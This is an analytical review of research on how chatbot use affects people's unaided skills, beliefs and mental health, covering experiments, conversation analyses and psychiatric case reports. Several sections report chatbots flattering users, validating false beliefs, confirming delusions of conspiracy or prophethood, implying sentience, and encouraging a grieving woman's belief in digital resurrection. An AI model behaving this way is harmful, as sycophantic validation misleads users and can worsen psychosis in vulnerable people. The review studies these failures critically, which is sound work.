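*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on the answers, and participants could skip any problem.

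| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the chatbot's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group (26 percent) but only 6 of 191 from the AI group (3 percent).

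This flaw could explain the whole gap. If the rule had removed people from both groups at the same rate, about 44 more would have left the AI group. If those 44 people solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the AI group must have solved about 75 percent of those problems, as the control group did. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the first experiment is weak evidence on its own.

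In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems without help. The researchers dropped only those who solved none of them or failed an attention check, which removed similar shares of the two groups. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points (d = 0.20), or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping could be due to chance.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. People who had used GPT-5 for five questions did worse on the next three, without it, than people who had worked alone throughout (d = 0.42), and they skipped more questions. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time. This experiment was much smaller, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about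 0.1 to 0.7 standard deviations. Together, the second and third experiments are good evidence that using a chatbot for a quarter of an hour can leave people doing somewhat worse alone than people who never had it.

### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used the chatbot. The table compares their unaided results with those of the control group.

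| Main use of the chatbot | People | Solved alone | Change since the first test, in points | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | +11 | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 | 7% |

The harm appears only among people who asked for answers. However, participants chose how to use the chatbot, and Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison may not show cause and effect. The people who ignored the chatbot did every problem alone, just as the control group did, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. The chatbot can hardly have caused that difference, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints. All the groups did about equally well on the first test, but three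 easy problems are a poor measure of ability.

A school experiment gives better evidence on hints, because the researchers decided which kind of help students could use. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version designed to protect learning, and some without AI.

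During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127 percent better. When the researchers took the AI away, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that they only matched the test scores of students who had practised alone. The practice results therefore greatly overstated how much the students with AI had learned.

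The way an AI system explains its answers may also affect how well people do without it later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people recommended exercises with an AI's help. They did better alone afterwards when the explanations had contrasted the AI's choice with another option than when they had covered only the AI's choice.

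The shop owner could ask for a hint, such as which costs to compare with sales, instead of asking whether the shop can afford another employee. This would give the owner practice in reading the accounts. But a hint leaves the last step to the owner, who may stop before reaching the conclusion if they dread it. None of these experiments tested hints on a question whose answer people would rather not know.

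### Judging news without the chatbot

Solving fraction problems has little to do with deciding what to believe. The closest test of whether people come to depend on a chatbot for the truth is a four-week study by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, in which 67 people judged whether news items were real.

Each item was a headline with a picture, and half were AI-generated fakes. Participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and judged them again. The chatbot could search the web and had instructions to persuade people who were wrong and support people who were right. Participants then judged new items without help. The researchers had removed six of their original 55 items because the chatbot misjudged them, so the study tested reliance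 on an unusually accurate source.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 points on the items they discussed with it. People who began with the wrong answer changed their minds in 81 percent of conversations. But participants' accuracy on new items, tested just after they used the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at spotting fake news, while their accuracy on real news hardly changed.

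MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes this as a fall compared with "before the study started". Both figures come from tests that people took just after using the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about two. The study therefore gives no sign that people learned to detect fakes, and only weak evidence that they lost lasting ability to do so.

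The larger fall is also hard to interpret, because no group did the same tasks without a chatbot. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have become briefly dependent on the chatbot after using it, or were simply tired. By the third session, people may also have been bored and put less effort into the final items. The sample is small and selective. Of the 105 people who signed up, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten for failing attention checks. Each person judged only four new items at the end of a session, so a single mistake changed their score by 25 points.

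These results are consistent with the experiments in which Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. A person can remember a correction about one claim without learning how to judge the next one. If a chatbot convinces the shop owner that last year's profit was an accounting error, the owner may remember this but still miss the same error next year.

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversation styles that might teach people more. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting new fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). But guiding questions were more strongly linked to how well people had done before the conversation (0.46), perhaps because the chatbot asked more of them when people were already good at the task. The researchers compared many styles, so some of these links may be due to chance.

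People judged their own learning poorly. Rani and colleagues classified 27 percent of participants as growing more confident that the AI was teaching them, although the group as a whole was not improving. They labelled another 21 percent "dependency developers", who gradually left more of the checking to the chatbot. These labels are less reliable than the test scores, because the paper uses the same participant's comments to illustrate both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

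### Learning less from a ready-made answer

Most people use a chatbot to finish a task rather than to pass a test, and any learning is a by-product. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this situation with 52 programmers who had to use Trio, a package of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible on two tasks, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

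The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it (d = 0.74), and they did not finish the tasks detectably faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn. None of the programmers had used Trio before, so this is evidence that those with AI learned less, not that they lost skills they already had.

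Screen recordings showed that the programmers who had AI used it in very different ways. Those who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or asked the AI to explain the code it had written, averaged 65 percent or more. This gap resembles the one between answers and hints and has the same weakness, since the programmers chose their own approach. Shen and Tamkin also divided them into six patterns of use, with only two to seven people in each.

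In any study of this kind, participants may use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and about a third of online participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings in the main study. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use other AI tools, but some may have ignored the request. It is hard to predict how this would affect their results, since people in either group could have cheated.

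Any outside source saves some effort, so worse reasoning may not be due to chatbots in particular. Marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this by comparing chatbots with ordinary web search. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad reports that people who learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary tended to develop shallower knowledge than people who used Google. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports that the research included seven experiments with 10,462 participants. The difference appeared even when both tools provided the same main facts. Melumad and Yun attribute it to chatbot users not having to find and combine sources themselves.

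In some of the experiments, participants used what they had learned to write advice for a friend. The researchers then showed this advice to 1,501 people who did not know how the writers had done their research. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these readers found the advice based on chatbots less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

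Shallow advice can still be correct, so these ratings do not show that chatbot users were more often wrong. The writers also had little reason to try hard. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. It also notes that the early experiments used imaginary situations, although later ones found the same pattern with topics that mattered to participants. A shop owner may understand cash flow better after reading several explanations than after reading a single summary, but has to be willing to keep reading.

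### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known study of whether people lose an established skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Several hospitals in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without the system before and after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent after it.

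Those six points could matter a great deal to patients, but the study was not an experiment, and other things may have changed at the hospitals over the same period. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats the result as a reason for further research because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

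A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
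|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In both groups, the difference between results before and after using AI could have been due to chance. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but there was no clear evidence that they learned from it. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

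The trial doesn't prove that the Polish result was a fluke. Its margin of error includes a fall of about five points among experienced doctors, close to the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. Since the trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, ordinary improvement with experience could have hidden some loss.

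Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might be less watchful while they are used to having help, then recover once it is gone. But no study has tested this by following the same doctors through both situations. In both countries, the AI only marked images, so these results are indirect evidence about chatbots that explain and persuade.

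### Missed practice, lower motivation or annoyance

People may do worse without a chatbot because they have had less practice, have become less willing to make an effort, or are annoyed at losing a useful tool. The remedy depends on the cause. A business owner who has missed practice can catch up by working through the accounts. Lower motivation would be more worrying, because someone who dreads what the accounts will show already has a reason to stop early.

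There is good evidence that people who rely on AI miss out on practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to solve puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five clues. People who never asked for help nearly doubled their speed between the first phase and the last, from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects a minute. Anyone who let AI solve the puzzles in between could have fallen behind this group without losing any ability.

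In the middle phase, the researchers offered two-thirds of the participants simulated AI help that revealed the position of one object at a time. Each request deducted part of a point, and the deduction was larger for some participants than for others. In the last phase, when nobody had help, all groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. But those who had been offered help at the smaller deduction took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help. This looks more like missed practice than lost motivation, since unmotivated people would probably have rushed.

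People's improvement correlated more strongly with how long they worked alone before asking for help than with how often they asked. This fits the idea that practice is what matters, but more determined people may have both worked alone longer and learned more. The experiment was also a mild test, because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

Wu and colleagues told participants in advance that help would be available only in the middle phase, and paid them for correct answers in the last phase. Liu and colleagues did neither, which may partly explain why they found a gap in accuracy. But the chatbot in their study also gave complete answers for free, so participants could skip far more practice. No experiment has varied the warning and the payment while keeping the help the same.

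Liu and colleagues think lower motivation is part of the explanation. If people get used to answers that arrive in seconds, working problems out themselves may start to feel slow. They may also lose the chance to find out what they can do alone. The increase in skipping supports this explanation, but the second fraction experiment, the largest of the three, showed no clear increase. People could also skip more because they have had less practice and find the problems harder.

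Annoyance at losing the chatbot is harder to rule out. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a sidebar, with worked solutions to the three opening problems, and removed it before the final test, so both groups saw a similar change on the screen. But the control group lost much less, since they had already seen the three solutions and the other group lost a chatbot that could answer everything. A surprise test the next day would help distinguish annoyance from missed practice, because only annoyance should have faded by then.

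### Recovery and longer use

Little is known about how long these effects last. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the chatbot and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin also gave their quiz straight after the tasks. In the news study, people started later sessions better than the end of their earlier ones would suggest, so they may recover between sessions, but the sample is too small to be sure. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025) that found a longer-lasting effect, in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework still did worse afterwards.

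Two widely reported studies are weaker evidence of lasting harm than their publicity suggested. In a 2025 survey, Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI more often scored lower on critical thinking. But as Shen and Tamkin note, such surveys can't establish cause. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. The other study, from MIT, recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. Lower brain activity during an assisted task may also mean only that the task took less effort.

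There is also evidence that AI can help people learn. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on how to use language models well, describes four large reviews from 2025 that combined the results of many studies. On average, using a language model was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. Those gains are evidence against dependence only where students took the final test without AI. According to the paper, no studies have yet measured the effects of language models over many years.

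Researchers therefore cannot say how two years of daily questions would affect the shop owner. The owner could get some idea by working out one month's profit alone before asking the chatbot, then comparing the answers. If the owner can no longer do the calculation, the experiments give some reason to ask the chatbot for hints rather than answers while relearning it.

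## How common is harmful dependence in everyday use?

Most of the studies so far took place under conditions researchers set up. The evidence on everyday use comes from surveys, real conversations, a four-week trial and medical records. None of it measures how often people use a chatbot to avoid an unwelcome fact, though some of it comes close.

### How many people ask

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 13 percent said they used chatbots to get news and one in ten said they used them for emotional support (*Americans and AI*, 2026). Far more, 42 percent, used them to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). These figures include anyone who uses a chatbot for these purposes, however rarely.

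The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 report. The University of Oxford says the share who get news from a chatbot every week rose from 7 to 10 percent. Among people under 35, the share was about one in six, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

Estimates of more personal use vary widely depending on what is measured. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which 24 percent of US adults had used chatbots for mental health, and another in which about 8 percent of UK adults used AI for "emotional purposes" each week. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that only 2.9 percent of Claude conversations involve emotional support, advice or companionship. That figure counts conversations rather than people, so it can be low even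 if many people sometimes use chatbots this way. These figures help show how many people could be harmed, but they don't measure actual harm.

### Three kinds of distortion

The largest study of possible harm, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, were looking for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

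| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential for it | How it could affect the shop owner |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot supports a false or doubtful belief | The chatbot agrees that a rival must be spreading rumours about the shop |
| Value judgements | The user lets the chatbot decide what is right or what matters | The owner asks whether closing the shop would be selfish, and accepts the verdict |
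| Actions | The user hands over a decision or message that depends on their values | The owner dismisses an employee with a letter that the chatbot wrote |

An interaction can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor could harm a patient, even if the doctor always acts well, because the doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about the illness. Similarly, the letter to the employee might express exactly what the owner wanted to say. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

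Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation, so losing that skill would not count. A shop owner who can no longer read accounts might meet the test, because they could not notice a wrong answer about the shop. But the study would probably miss this case, because it assesses conversations one at a time, and each conversation in two years of sensible answers about prices and suppliers would look harmless. People who worry mainly about lost skills could therefore accept the study's low rates and still be worried.

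### How a model classified the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected was mild, validating a questionable belief was moderate, and confirming a delusion was severe. Opus also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

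To check these ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations, chosen to include many serious cases. Across 350 ratings, Opus gave the same answer as the person 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. Coming within one level is an easy standard, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail it only when the person had answered "severe". In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku wrongly removed about 12 percent of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

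These checks are too small to show how accurate the rarest ratings are. Opus found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of the whole sample, or about 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about half of the 1,140 would be errors. A check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare. Opus may also have overlooked real cases, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

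### Rare overall, more common in personal conversations

| What the researchers counted | Conversations included | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | All | 0.076% |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | All | 0.048% |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | All | 0.018% |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgements | All | None found |
| Moderate or severe potential for any distortion | Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
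| Moderate or severe potential for any distortion | Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any distortion | Software development | Under 1% |

The figure for relationships is about a hundred times the figure in the first row, but it covers all three distortions and includes moderate cases. A user who regularly asked the chatbot for moral judgments, such as whether they were a good person, could count as a moderate case. Still, the overall rates are a poor guide to the risks of personal advice, because software development made up about 40 percent of all conversations.

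Claude distorted beliefs more often by validating what the user already thought, or by confidently answering questions it lacked the information to answer, than by inventing facts, which was rare. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In the severe cases, Claude told some users that they were the target of a conspiracy and others that they were prophets.

Users often sought this validation themselves. They asked questions such as "am I crazy?", then built on the replies and rarely tested them. The potential for distortion grew in most of these conversations. People also asked who was right in a quarrel and accepted Claude's description of a partner as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Others sent messages that Claude had written for them, and a few came back to say "it wasn't me".

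These conversations support the view that agreeable chatbots help people believe what they want to believe. But people who ask for validation are not always avoiding the truth. Someone who asks "am I crazy?" gives the chatbot a chance to say something unwelcome, and a frank chatbot could do so. Frankness may not be enough for everyone, though. Some anxious users kept asking the same question despite consistent answers, and Claude often told them they were seeking reassurance.

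The researchers also grouped 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of reliance, which would be about 0.26 percent of the sample. In the severe cases, people asked for guidance before almost everything they did, and even asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the 3,850 conversations came from people who seemed to have no effective support from anyone else.

### Ratings and the trend over time

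Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users gave much lower ratings when they had acted against their own values, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Ratings might therefore help a company find messages that people wish they hadn't sent, but not false beliefs that people still hold.

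Users rated only the answers they received, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they would have liked franker answers less. Chatbots also aren't necessarily trained to give the answers that users rate highly. The researchers tested a scoring model of the kind that companies use in preference training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out answers that take over a user's judgement. When they picked the answers that the model scored highest, the share of harmful answers barely changed, so the model did little to prevent such answers, though it didn't strongly encourage them either.

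In the rated conversations, the potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase continued for several months, so the new models are unlikely to explain all of it. People were also having more conversations about personal subjects, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Better models could also have caused part of the apparent rise, because if fewer people complained about simple failures, troubled conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not tell which of these explanations were correct.

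### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues could not see what people did after a conversation, or follow them from one conversation to another. Someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot, so the researchers think they probably undercounted actual harm. But a true belief can also look false in a transcript. For example, Opus could not check whether a user's colleagues really were plotting against them.

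At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The number of people affected is unknown, because one person can have several of these conversations. Suppose 1,000 people have 100,000 conversations in total, and 76 of those conversations have this potential. All 76 could belong to one person, or to 76 people with one each, so between 0.1 and 7.6 percent of users could be affected. The study cannot narrow this range, and rates on other chatbots may differ because their models and users differ.

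### Four weeks of daily use

A trial that follows the same people can measure dependence more directly. Shi and colleagues' results on whom people want to confide in came from a trial in which participants used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported how those participants' loneliness and dependence changed.

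The researchers measured *emotional dependence*, which means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when it is unavailable. This differs from epistemic dependence, because a person can believe everything a chatbot tells them without missing it when it is gone. The researchers also measured problematic use, such as compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

The researchers gave participants different subjects to discuss and randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended up less dependent than people who used text. Those who discussed personal subjects were less dependent but slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything. These differences were all small. Comparing people with the same amount of use also weakens the benefit of random assignment, because the assigned version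 affected how long people talked.

The best-known result is only a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so a quarrel with a friend, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, unlike the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

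Few participants were heavy users. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. After the first week, participants' dependence averaged 1.45 on a five-point scale, close to the minimum. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

One of its correlations is relevant to the shop owner, who mostly asks about prices and contracts. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer, those assigned non-personal subjects tended to be more dependent than those who could discuss anything. Fang and colleagues suggest that such users may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and lose confidence in their own, but did not measure this.

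### Delusions that grow in long conversations

The most serious reports concern people whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by AI, had documented almost 300 such cases by early 2026, according to Chandra and colleagues. Because people come forward themselves, this number can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among users.

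Moore and colleagues obtained the complete chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a model to label them and compared a sample of its labels with their own, which matched about 78 percent of the time. Users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent.

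More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, but this figure is hard to interpret. The researchers' definition included summarising what the user had just said, which a good listener also does, and summaries appeared in 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study doesn't show how these conversations differed from long conversations in which people stayed well.

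Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to send them. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, but the problem persists in newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current models parts of real conversations from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and the models still produced the kinds of replies that occur in such spirals. The test could not show how a user would have reacted.

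Psychiatrists have proposed a feedback loop to explain these cases. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) named it after a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. As in the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated, the user's growing certainty and the chatbot's validation reinforce each other. The user may also grow attached to the chatbot and see less of people who would disagree. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be worse for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

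Researchers tested whether a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia by simulating 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing the user and the other the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model can adapt to a paranoid user in an unhelpful way. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no human took part.

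### Cause or symptom

Medical records better show how often clinicians see such cases. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose psychosis appeared linked to chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64 percent of these cases, and rarely that it had set off new ones.

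In Denmark, researchers searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients, according to PsyPost. They found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, as Aarhus University's *New research* reports. That rate, about 0.07 percent, is roughly five times the Tennessee rate, but it includes suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions. Both studies could find only patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, so they missed anyone whose doctor never asked and people who never sought treatment.

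Another 28 patients in Tennessee had delusions about AI, but their records contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot. People with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology, so a delusion about ChatGPT doesn't have to come from talking to it. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis did seem linked to chatbot use, 24 sought care after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's flattery may partly explain this, but more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about them.

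It is especially hard to tell whether the psychosis or the heavy chatbot use came first. Among the 28 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use, 61 percent were in their first episode, compared with 29 percent of those who had only delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot could make their illness worse, but the illness could also be why they spend so much time with the chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed he was receiving coded messages when he sought treatment, and who started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only later.

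*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed published case, involving a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot told her that it could never replace him, but as she kept pressing, it began to describe tools for "digital resurrection" and told her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

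Her doctors read the chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped the delusion form. But she had also lost sleep, was taking a prescription stimulant, had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later, after another period of little sleep, the delusion came back. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the chatbot had done little to encourage her this time. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* takes the strict view that evidence of this kind cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

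Her first episode is also one of the few documented cases of someone hearing a painful truth from a chatbot and asking again until the answer changed. A franker chatbot would have kept giving its first answer. The second episode suggests that even this might not protect someone who is already ill.
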